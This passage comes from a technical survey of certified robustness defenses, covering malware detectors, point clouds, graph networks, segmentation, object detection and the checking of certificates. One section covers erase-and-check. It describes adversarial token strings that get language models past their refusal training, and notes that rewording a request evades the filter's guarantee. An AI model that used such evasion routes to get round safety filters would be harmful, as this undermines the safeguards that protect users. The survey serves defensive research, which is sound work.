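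| Size of the change | Overwriting bytes | Adding bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

### What added content does to the count

Appending bytes narrows the lead less than overwriting them because the original votes remain. A new window classified as benign narrows the lead by one vote, while an existing window whose classification changes from malicious to benign narrows it by two. Gibert and colleagues therefore require a lead of only Δ votes to certify against appended content, again with Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1.

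This requirement can be one vote too low. Suppose a 768-byte file has two 512-byte windows, the second only half full, and both vote "malicious". The lead of 2 meets the requirement for 512 appended bytes. But those bytes fill the second window and start a third. If the second and third windows then vote "benign", "benign" wins 2 to 1.

Inserting bytes in the middle of a file shifts every byte after them, which changes almost all later windows. DRSM's count therefore holds for overwritten or appended bytes, but not for insertions. Gibert and colleagues solve this by padding the file's headers and sections with zeros until each one fills a whole number of windows. A new section then occupies its own windows, and the sections after it are split into the same windows as before.

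The padding also fixes the example above if the appended bytes start a new window, but the shortfall remains if the attacker extends a section whose last window was partly padding or changes the file's header to register a new section. A safe count allows two votes for every existing window that changes and one for every new window. This correction would make little difference for files with hundreds of windows.

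A program, unlike an image, has no fixed size. An attacker who doubles the size of a file can add as many votes as the original file had, so no certificate can cover an attack that large. In tests, detection accuracy also fell sharply when the added content was at least as large as the original file.

The method performed well against smaller attacks. Gibert and colleagues combined several attacks on 500 malicious files, and MalConv's accuracy fell to 33.0%. Voting over 512-byte windows detected 85.2% of the attacked files and had certified 81.6%. RS-Del detected 66.0%, but Gibert and colleagues report deleting only 3% of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90%, so the comparison may underestimate RS-Del.

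*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) also tests a smoothed classifier. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) instead combines a preprocessing step with a monotone detector, whose score can't fall as its input features increase. An attacker who can only add such features therefore can't make the file look more benign to the detector.

### Erase-and-check for harmful prompts

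Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can sometimes get past this training by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens (words or word fragments). In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) defend against such strings with a method called erase-and-check.

The method uses a safety filter, a separate model that classifies a prompt as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the prompt as received and on every version with up to d tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the method rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original request.

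This is a form of certified detection, in which rejecting the prompt is the alarm. It doesn't need a vote margin because an attacker wants a harmful prompt to pass as safe and gains nothing from having a safe prompt rejected.

Certified accuracy on harmful prompts equals the filter's accuracy on the unattacked prompts, whatever the value of d. The filter achieved 92% on 520 prompts with Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task.

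A larger d means more computation and more opportunities to reject a safe prompt by mistake. The number of checks also depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 30-token prompt, the counts are:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Checks for up to 6 added tokens | Checks for up to 20 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 | about 1.05 billion |

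With DistilBERT on an A100 GPU, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds per prompt, and 98.3% of safe prompts passed. Checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. With Llama 2, 97% of safe prompts passed when the method erased up to 20 tokens from the end. Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens for a block anywhere in the prompt because accuracy and running time became much worse.

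They generated the safe prompts with ChatGPT. Real users' prompts may be harder to tell apart from harmful ones, for example when someone asks about a dangerous chemical for a legitimate reason, so the false alarm rate could be higher in practice.

A faster version checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds, but it has no guarantee because the sample may leave out the shortened prompt that matches the original request.

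*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* shows that as the probability of masking each token approaches 1, random masking's certificates against added suffixes approach those obtained by deletion.

The guarantee covers only added tokens. An attacker can get around it by rewording the request or replacing some of its words, because erasing tokens then no longer recovers a prompt that the filter is known to flag. The filters in these experiments are also old by the standards of 2026. A better filter would raise certified accuracy without any change to the proof, and by making fewer mistakes on shortened safe prompts, it would make larger values of d practical.

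## Certifying point clouds, graphs, segmentation and multi-label outputs

A point cloud is the set of 3D points that a laser scanner records from an object's surface. The points have no order, so an added point doesn't move the others, whereas bytes inserted into a file shift everything after them. An ablation can therefore be a random subset of the points, and the proof only has to allow for a change in the number of possible subsets.

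### Point clouds

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies random subsets of k points and returns the most common label. The network needs no special value to mark removed points, because point-cloud classifiers such as PointNet take an unordered set as input.

Suppose the clean cloud has n points, the attacked cloud has t, and they share s. The clean cloud then has C(n, k) ablations and the attacked cloud has C(t, k), of which C(s, k) are the same. In the worst case, the winning label loses the C(n, k) − C(s, k) ablations that disappear, and the runner-up gains all C(t, k) − C(s, k) new ones. As a share of the clean cloud's ablations, the vote margin must therefore exceed

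1 + C(t, k)/C(n, k) − 2C(s, k)/C(n, k).

If the attacker changes r points, t = n and s = n − r, so the condition is the same as for pixels. Adding points leaves every original ablation in place, so the winner loses no votes, while deleting points creates no new ablations, so the rival gains none. The table gives the resulting conditions, with figures calculated for n = 2,048 and k = 16.

| Attack on r points | Margin must exceed | Margin for 30 points | Most points a unanimous vote can certify |
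|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | 2 − 2C(n−r, k)/C(n, k) | 42.2% | 86 |
| Adding | C(n+r, k)/C(n, k) − 1 | 26.3% | 90 |
| Deleting | 1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k) | 21.1% | 2,032 |

The last figure requires an exact count. If all 10,000 sampled ablations agree, the certificate covers about 630 deletions. When the attacker can mix all three operations, changing r points is the worst case, so the first row covers every mixture. Liu and colleagues also proved that no larger certificate is possible without knowing more about the base classifier.

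PointGuard was tested on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models in 40 categories, with the settings in the table and 10,000 ablations per cloud. It certified 69.7% of the test clouds against 30 changed points, while an attack of that size reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to zero. Against 50, 100 and 150 deleted points, it certified 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%. DUP-Net, an uncertified defense that discards outlying points, had 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% accuracy under one particular attack that deleted the same numbers of points. PointGuard's certified figures are at most 4.2 percentage points below DUP-Net's, which a stronger attack could lower.

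The paper also reports 0% certified accuracy for Gaussian noise against 30 changed points, but that result was inevitable. Moving just one point can shift the cloud by a distance of 2√3, or about 3.46. Certifying against a shift that large at the noise level used, 0.5, would require a vote share within a few trillionths of 100%, which no practical number of samples can establish.

*PointCert* (2023) later introduced a deterministic certificate for point clouds.

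### Graphs with few edges

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In Cora-ML, a standard test set, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and each node's features record which words the paper contains. A graph neural network predicts a paper's subject from its own features and those of nearby papers. An attacker might add or remove citations or words.

Both the edges and the words can be written as long lists of zeros and ones, almost all zeros. Flipping every entry with the same small probability can therefore add more ones than the list had. On Cora-ML, a probability of 1% would add about 28 random edges per node, while the average node has 6 real ones. To avoid this, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, flip ones to zeros with a high probability p₋ and zeros to ones with a very low probability p₊.

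This is closer to the random replacement of Lee and colleagues than to ablation, since nothing marks the flipped entries. To certify a prediction against r₁ added and r₀ deleted entries, the method groups the noisy copies by how many of the attacker's r₁ + r₀ entries the noise flipped. Within a group, every copy has the same ratio of its probability under the clean graph to its probability under the attacked one. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the winning label's votes come from the groups with the highest ratios, and adds up the probabilities of those groups under the attacked graph. If the total exceeds one half, the prediction is certified.

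There are only r₁ + r₀ + 1 groups, however large the graph. For ImageNet images, having so few groups cut the time to calculate Lee and colleagues' certificate from four days to 2.5 milliseconds, not counting the time to collect the votes.

When p₊ is zero, the noise only deletes entries, and the method gives the same bound as RS-Del for byte sequences. With p₋ = 0.8, even a unanimous vote can certify at most 3 entries added by an attacker. Each added entry multiplies the winning label's guaranteed share of the vote by 0.8, and 0.8⁴ is below one half. Entries deleted by an attacker are much easier to certify, because every randomly reduced copy of the attacked graph could also have come from the clean one.

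Bojchevski and colleagues measured the average number of changed features that each method could certify for a graph neural network:

| Method | Deleted features | Added features |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flip rates of 0.1 (Lee and colleagues) | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Random ablation, keeping 20% of entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

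Random ablation and the last setting both hide 80% of the words in a paper, and they certify about the same number of additions. Ablation certifies far fewer deletions because its proof treats any ablation that keeps a changed entry as lost, whether the change added or deleted a word.

A certificate against edge deletions is also useful when an attacker has already added edges to the graph the defender receives. The clean graph is then the received graph with some edges deleted, so the certificate shows that both get the same prediction. Certificates against added edges were the hardest to obtain, probably because a few false citations can outweigh a paper's real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three networks they tested was really robust, especially to edge changes.

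### Blocking messages from captured nodes

An attacker who takes over a social media account can rewrite everything on it, which may change thousands of features at once. A certificate that only bounds the number of changed features gives almost no protection against this. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) instead certifies predictions against an attacker who controls ρ whole nodes.

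Most graph neural networks work by passing messages. In each layer, every node combines its own information with that of its neighbors, so in a two-layer network a prediction depends only on nodes up to two edges away. The defense deletes each edge with probability p_d and hides all the features of each node with probability p_a, then takes a vote over many such copies. An attacked node can affect a vote only if its features stay visible and at least one path from it to the target survives. For a node w, the chance of this is at most

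Δ_w = (1 − p_a) × [1 − ∏(1 − (1 − p_d)^ℓ)],

where the product runs over all paths from w to the target that are short enough to matter, and ℓ is the number of edges in each path. For ρ nodes, the defender takes the ρ largest values and combines them as

Δ = 1 − (1 − Δ₁) × … × (1 − Δ_ρ).

The prediction is certified if the vote margin exceeds 2Δ, as in random ablation.

One tested setting was p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794. An attacked node joined to the target by a single edge then reaches it in 14.2% of the copies, and an attacked node two edges away, connected by a single path, reaches it in 9.8%. A unanimous vote could certify the prediction against up to 4 attacked nodes of the first kind or 6 of the second. If the defense only hid features, every node would reach the target in 20.6% of the copies, and the limit would be 3.

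With this setting, the classifier was 79% accurate on Cora-ML. It also used a connection that passes the target's own features to the network unhidden. This improves accuracy but removes any guarantee if the attacker controls the target.

Scholten and colleagues certified Cora-ML in 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds to find the paths, compared with up to 25 minutes for the method of Bojchevski and colleagues. They needed about 2,000 samples instead of a million. More samples measure the vote more precisely, but this soon stops helping because Δ caps the certificate however one-sided the vote is.

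The defender has to know the graph's edges to calculate Δ, and an attacker who can add edges can create new paths to the target. Reducing the number of edges in Cora-ML in advance from 15,962 to 14,606 made the certificates considerably stronger at the same 80% clean accuracy. But this assumes the attacker acts only after the defender has chosen which edges to remove.

### Exact votes over parts of a graph

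Recent work on graphs has replaced random samples with fixed partitions, much as Hammoudeh and Lowd did for pixels. *AGNNCert* (2025) uses a hash function to divide a graph's edges among a fixed number of subgraphs, classifies each subgraph and takes a vote. If the hash depends only on the edge, adding or deleting an edge changes one subgraph and therefore at most one vote. The guarantee is exact, and a lead of more than 2r votes certifies a prediction against r changed edges.

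*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks with Arbitrary Perturbations* (2025) divides the training graphs in the same way and trains a separate classifier on each set of subgraphs. This extends the guarantee to cover tampering with the training data.

More partitions allow larger certificates but leave each classifier with less training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that on Cora-ML, with 30% of the nodes used for training, using more than 100 partitions would leave some partitions with no labeled nodes. The method compensates by predicting missing edges and using the classifiers to generate extra training labels, without which the guarantees were trivial. Clean accuracy was around 80% for the defense against altered labels, 76% against altered edges and 67% against both.

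### Segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a label, such as "road" or "sky", to every pixel. Column smoothing doesn't apply directly, because the network would have to label every pixel in the image, including those outside the one narrow strip it receives.

In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) solve this with Demasked Smoothing, which first uses an inpainting model to reconstruct the hidden areas of a picture from the visible ones. An ordinary segmentation network then labels the result, so neither network needs retraining. The proof still holds because the inpainting model receives only the masked picture. If the mask hides the patch, the reconstruction is the same with or without the attack.

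The masks also spread the visible pixels across the image. The defense divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies, each showing every fifth column, starting from a different one. A patch can overlap two neighboring columns and so affect two copies. Each pixel's final label is the majority vote of the five copies, and the defense certifies a pixel only if all five agree. An attacker who changes two votes then still leaves a 3–2 majority for the original label, whereas a 4–1 vote could become 2–3.

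A test on 200 images from ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with 150 classes, shows how much each step contributes. "Mean overlap", measured on clean images, is the area shared by a class's predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

| Method | Mean overlap | Pixels certified and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single columns, no inpainting | 0.4% | 28.0% |
| Single columns, inpainted | 9.1% | 45.0% |
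| Demasked Smoothing | 19.1% | 47.1% |

The first row shows why the share of certified pixels can be misleading. A network can label many pixels correctly by recognizing only a few common classes that fill large areas.

On all 2,000 ADE20K validation images, Yatsura and colleagues compared several masks against patches covering 0.5% of the picture, using a stronger segmentation network:

| Visible areas | Copies | Mean overlap, clean | Pixels certified and correct |
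|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | 5 | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Rows | 5 | 16.3% | 31.7% |
| Blocks, patch affects at most 3 copies | 7 | 19.9% | 38.6% |
| Blocks, patch affects at most 4 copies | 9 | 18.8% | 34.4% |

Columns may do best because most of the scenes have a horizon, so a column crosses the ground, the sky and whatever stands between them.

Without the defense, the same network's mean overlap is 53.1%, so recovery reduces it by more than half. The defense also protects small objects poorly. Averaged over all classes, it certified 13.0% of each class's pixels, compared with 41.3% for classes that typically fill more than a fifth of the images they appear in. Mean overlap has no certified figure, because certifying it would require a limit on how many uncertified pixels the attacker can add to each class.

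Certified detection keeps the network's original output and raises alarms on individual pixels. Against patches covering 1% of the image, it certified 63.6% of pixels, with false alarms on 20% of the correctly labeled ones. Where alarms are acceptable, detection is far more usable than recovery, which degrades the segmentation of every clean image.

### Object detection

An object detector returns a list of labeled boxes rather than a single answer, so *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies each object separately, and only against attacks that try to hide it. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and masks each side of each line separately, giving 120 masked images. It runs the detector on these and the original, then merges duplicate boxes. An object is certified if, for every permitted patch position, some mask covers the whole patch and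 still leaves a box on the object that is sure to survive the merging. By default, a box from a masked image qualifies if more than 40% of its area lies on the object. The guarantee is only that the final output contains a correctly labeled box covering some part of the object.

The defense doesn't need the patch's size or shape to make predictions, and it lowered the detector's clean average precision by only about one point. The guarantee depends heavily on where the patch can go. On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, one version certified 58.9% of objects against a 1% patch well away from the object and 46.7% against one nearby, but only 18.0% if the patch could cover part of the object, as a sticker on a stop sign would. Xiang and colleagues give no guarantee against false boxes, so an attacker may still be able to make a car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.

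### Several labels for one image

A multi-label classifier lists everything in a picture, such as "dog", "bicycle" and "person". *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and protects each answer with an existing defense, which in its tests is PatchCleanser. The certificate for each image assumes that every uncertified answer is wrong, so an uncertified class counts as missed if it is present and as a false report if it is absent. Adding up these counts over a test set gives lower bounds on recall, the share of the labels present that the classifier finds, and on precision, the share of its reported labels that are correct.

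This is too pessimistic for a single patch, which can only be in one place. If "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner and "person" only to one near the top, the attacker cannot hide all three. Jacob and colleagues therefore count the vulnerable classes at each patch position and use the largest count. In this example, certified recall rises from zero to one third.

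On MS-COCO, which has 80 classes, the defense reduced average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall) from 91.1% to 85.3% on clean images. Against patches covering 2% of the image, certified average precision was 41.8% with the simple count and 44.9% when the method accounted for the patch's position. The large gap between clean and certified results probably comes from small objects, which PatchCleanser usually handles poorly.

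## Checking a certificate before relying on it

A vote margin above 2Δ guarantees the prediction only against the attacks for which the defender calculated Δ. The easiest mistake is to check the patch's area but not its shape.

### Patch shape

Levine and Feizi state their theorem for square patches, but for columns the proof uses only the patch's width. With 19-pixel columns, a patch 8 pixels wide and 128 high touches 8 + 19 − 1 = 26 of the 224 columns, so the winning label must lead by more than 52 votes. The same patch on its side touches 146 columns, so the label would have to lead by more than 292 votes, which is impossible with 224 votes.

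An upright strip also spans more pixel columns when it tilts. The 8 × 128 strip spans 32 columns at about 11 degrees from vertical, and beyond about 43 degrees even a unanimous vote cannot certify the image.

The defender can check the code by entering the patch in both orientations. If an 8 × 128 patch and a 128 × 8 patch produce the same Δ for columns, the code is using the area or the wrong side.

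Keeping rows instead of columns makes tall strips the problem instead of wide ones, so a defender who can't predict the strip's direction needs a method that handles both. The defender can add the 224 row votes to the 224 column votes, or use block smoothing, where a patch w pixels wide and h high touches (w + s − 1)(h + s − 1) blocks of side s. The table shows the margin each method needs, as a share of all its votes, calculated for 19-pixel bands and 75-pixel blocks.

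| Patch, width × height | Columns | Rows | Columns and rows together | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 8 × 128 | 23% | impossible | 77% | 66% |
| 128 × 8 | impossible | 23% | 77% | 66% |

Both remedies can certify an image against strips in either direction, but only when the vote is very one-sided. Blocks need the smaller margin of the two, but they take far more computation and, against square patches, have certified fewer ImageNet images than columns have.

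Detection is easier. The defender can return the column label and raise an alarm if the row label differs. Suppose the two labels agree on the clean image and each has a margin above 52. A tall strip can't change the column label, and a flat strip can't change the row label, so any change in the returned label triggers the alarm. *CrossCert* proves that this rule works for any two recovery defenses that give the clean image the same label, if at least one of them is certified against the attack. A strongly tilted strip can still defeat both classifiers.

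### Several patches

Two 32 × 32 patches can touch up to 2 × 50 = 100 columns, so the margin must exceed 200 of the 224 votes. The worst case is when the patches are side by side and far enough apart that no column touches both. If one is directly above the other, together they touch only 50 columns.

With 19-pixel columns, a unanimous vote can certify a prediction against two equal square patches only if each is at most 37 pixels wide. *MRCert* reports that neither its voting defense nor PatchCURE certified any ImageNet images against two 48-pixel patches.

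An attacker with a fixed total area gains by splitting it into several patches. A single 1,024-pixel square touches 50 columns, while two 23-pixel squares with about the same total area touch 82. Four 16-pixel squares with the same total area touch 136, more than half of all columns. This matters for attacks like the one on the stop sign, which used several stickers.

The safest way to find Δ is to count, for each permitted attack, the ablations that contain at least one attacked pixel, and take the largest count. This includes the extra votes that an attack can affect when strided columns wrap around the image edge.

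### The image that arrives may already be attacked

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean images, but a deployed system may receive an image that has already been attacked. With column smoothing, a margin above 2Δ on the received image proves that the classifier would give the clean image the same label, because undoing the attack only changes pixels inside one patch.

Zhou and colleagues credit this use of certificates to Yatsura and colleagues. This use requires a small change to code written for test sets. For example, Zhou and colleagues define the certificate in *CostCert* as a check on the votes for the true label. The true label of a received image is unknown, so the code has to check the votes for the returned label instead.

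A certified label may be wrong, whether the image is clean or attacked. The voting defense in *MRCert* mislabels 28.6% of clean ImageNet images, and an attacked version of one of these could receive a certificate for the wrong label.

An attacker can also remove the certificate without changing the label. Suppose the top class gets 180 votes on a clean image and the runner-up gets 44, and a 32-pixel patch can affect 50 votes. The margin of 136 is more than twice 50, so the patch can't change the label. If the attacker switches 50 votes to the runner-up, the count becomes 130–94. The system still returns the right label, but the margin of 36 is too small to certify the attacked image.

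The received image is guaranteed to pass the check after any attack only if the clean image's margin exceeds 4Δ, which here means a margin of more than 200 votes out of 224. Certifying the clean image against two patches requires the same margin, because any image one patch away from the attacked image is at most two patches away from the clean one.

### Certifying attacked images with masks

PatchCURE cannot certify an image once a patch has changed the network's unmasked answer. *MRCert* removes this limitation by using more masks. It predicts a label as follows:

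1. If every picture with two masks gets the same label as the unmasked picture, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
4. If there is no such pair, return the label of the unmasked picture.

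A clean image usually stops at step 1, and an attacked one usually stops at step 2, with a mask that covers the patch. Step 3 is for images with two patches.

The certificate requires one more mask than the prediction did, because the proof must cover another patch somewhere else. A label from step 1 must stay the same under every combination of three masks. For a label from step 2, there must be a mask whose label stays the same when any three more are added. Labels from steps 3 and 4 never receive a certificate.

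Zhou and colleagues call an image "round-trip certified" if it and all its attacked versions are guaranteed to receive certificates. For MRCert, this requires the classifier to give the same label under every combination of four masks. The table gives their results on clean ImageNet images.

| Patch | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
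| 16 × 16 | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 × 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 × 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 × 32 | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 × 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 × 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The voting defense loses much more at 32 pixels because the margin it requires is already high. With 19-pixel columns, 4Δ is 136 votes for a 16-pixel patch and 200 for a 32-pixel patch.

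The team also attacked 500 ImageNet pictures. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network got every picture wrong. MRCert labeled 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%, which is above the guaranteed 15.6%, as expected. PatchCURE labeled 62.2% correctly and certified none. With 16-pixel patches, MRCert certified 44.2% and PatchCURE certified 12.8%, but PatchCURE certified only pictures on which the patch had not fooled the network.

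MRCert therefore gives fewer correct answers than PatchCURE under attack. It is the better choice only if the system treats certified answers differently from uncertified ones, for instance by acting on certified answers automatically and sending the others to a person.

### When no alarm goes off

A detection defense can fail to raise an alert on an attacked image and still return the wrong label. Yatsura and colleagues' detection theorem for segmentation applies only to a pixel that passes the check on both the clean image and the attacked one. A system that has only the received image can't confirm that the pixel passes on the clean image.

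Suppose a network correctly classifies a clean picture of a dog, but its prediction changes to "cat" when one particular mask hides the dog's head. If an attacker puts a patch inside that area, the mask covers the patch and the prediction under that mask is still "cat". If the patch also changes the prediction to "cat" for the unmasked picture and under every other mask, all the predictions agree and the attack raises no alarm. The theorem doesn't cover this picture because the clean version fails the check.

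*CrossCert* addresses the opposite problem, an attacker who triggers alarms to stop the system from acting. It runs PatchCleanser and a column-voting defense on the same image and returns PatchCleanser's label. It raises an alarm if the two labels differ or if no mask passes PatchCleanser's second round. *CrossCert* changes that round to try every mask, so an image PatchCleanser can certify always passes, even under attack.

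CrossCert issues two kinds of certificate for a clean image. To issue the usual detection certificate, the defense lists, for each patch position, the wrong labels that each of its two components could return, and checks that no label appears on both lists. An "unwavering" certificate means that no attack can change the label or trigger an alarm. It requires both components to certify the image with the same label.

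| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.73% | 81.79% | 81.55% |
| Certified detection | 67.84% | 63.15% | 59.51% |
| Certified recovery (PatchCleanser alone) | 61.86% | 57.83% | 54.63% |
| Unwavering | 44.68% | 39.52% | 35.48% |

The column vote probably limits the unwavering figures, since they are close to the share of images that column smoothing can certify on its own. CrossCert's certified detection rate was also almost 11 percentage points lower than ViP's in the same experiments with 2% patches. Accepting this lower rate is reasonable only if alarms are disruptive. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took about 41 hours, and PatchCleanser accounted for five-sixths of that time.

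*CrossCert* gives the example of a certified passport photo that a border machine could match with a live image, even if the traveler's face is injured or partly covered. The proof doesn't cover this case because it requires the two images to be identical outside one patch, and a new photograph of the same face differs from the old one almost everywhere.

### Error rates over a whole test set

In random ablation, the error rate α applies to each image separately. At α = 0.05, MNIST's 10,000 test images could produce up to 500 false certificates on average, which would make the reported certified accuracy about five percentage points too high.

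A defender who wants 95% confidence that none of the 10,000 certificates is false can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the images, which gives α = 0.000005 for each. This stricter α only slightly raises the number of votes required. To certify an MNIST digit against 8 changed pixels with k = 45, the winning label needs about 8,925 of 10,000 sampled votes instead of 8,840.

The ablations must also be unpredictable. If the code always uses the same random seed, an attacker can find the pixels that appear most often in the sampled ablations and change those. With 10,000 ablations of an MNIST digit, the 8 most frequent pixels would affect roughly 41% of the sampled votes, while any 8 pixels affect 37.8% of the full vote over all possible ablations. The attack could then change the returned label even though the certificate is correct for the full vote.

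Prediction and certification need separate samples. To test whether the code uses them, the defender can replace the base classifier with a fair coin toss between two labels. Each label's true share is then one half, so the lower bound p should exceed 0.5 in at most 5% of runs at α = 0.05. If the code picks the leading label and estimates its share from the same sample, the bound will exceed 0.5 in about 10% of runs.

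### Attacks inside and outside the guarantee

Levine and Feizi attacked column smoothing on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using 4-pixel columns. The votes have no usable gradient, so the attack followed the gradient of the network's average probability for the correct label. It took 150 steps from each of 80 random starts per image and checked the real vote after every step. Column smoothing was significantly more accurate under this attack than an undefended ResNet-18, and its accuracy stayed above the certified lower bound.

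The second attack slightly changed every pixel in all 32 columns, so the certificate gave no protection. Under this attack, column smoothing was somewhat less accurate than the undefended network. A defender who also expects this kind of attack needs another defense against it.

If an attack succeeds on a certified image, either the code is wrong or the attack exceeded the certificate's stated limits. Running attacks therefore tests the implementation, which is useful for *CrossCert* because Zhou and colleagues ran no attacks against it and acknowledge that the code may contain bugs.

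An ordinary attack can easily miss a small counting error, because real patches rarely change every vote they touch. In a stricter test, which doesn't run the network, the defender takes each patch position, gives every touched vote to the runner-up, and checks that the winner stays the same. This would expose code that accepts a margin of exactly 2Δ when the runner-up wins ties. With Δ = 50, for example, a 162–62 vote can become 112–112. *CrossCert* could lead readers to make this mistake, because its text gives the condition as a lead of "at least 2Δ" while the formula beside it requires more than 2Δ.

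The defender should also fill a patch with random content and confirm that the network's outputs don't change for ablations that exclude the patch. These outputs can change if a ResNet is still in training mode, because some of its layers then rescale each ablation's features using averages over the whole batch. A patch in one ablation can then influence the vote of another, and the proof no longer applies.

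Attacks also help show how pessimistic a certificate is. True worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under an actual attack, so certified accuracy can understate it by at most the gap between the two. The table compares the figures Zhou and colleagues report for ImageNet.

| Defense | Patch | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert | 16 × 16 | 57.8% | 62.4% | 4.6 points |
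| PatchCURE | 16 × 16 | 63.5% | 67.6% | 4.1 points |
| MRCert | 32 × 32 | 39.5% | 49.0% | 9.5 points |
| PatchCURE | 32 × 32 | 53.4% | 62.2% | 8.8 points |

The attack figures come from only 500 images, so each has a margin of error of about four points. Both defenses also faced the same attacked images. Attacks designed for each defense might lower its accuracy further, which would narrow the gap.
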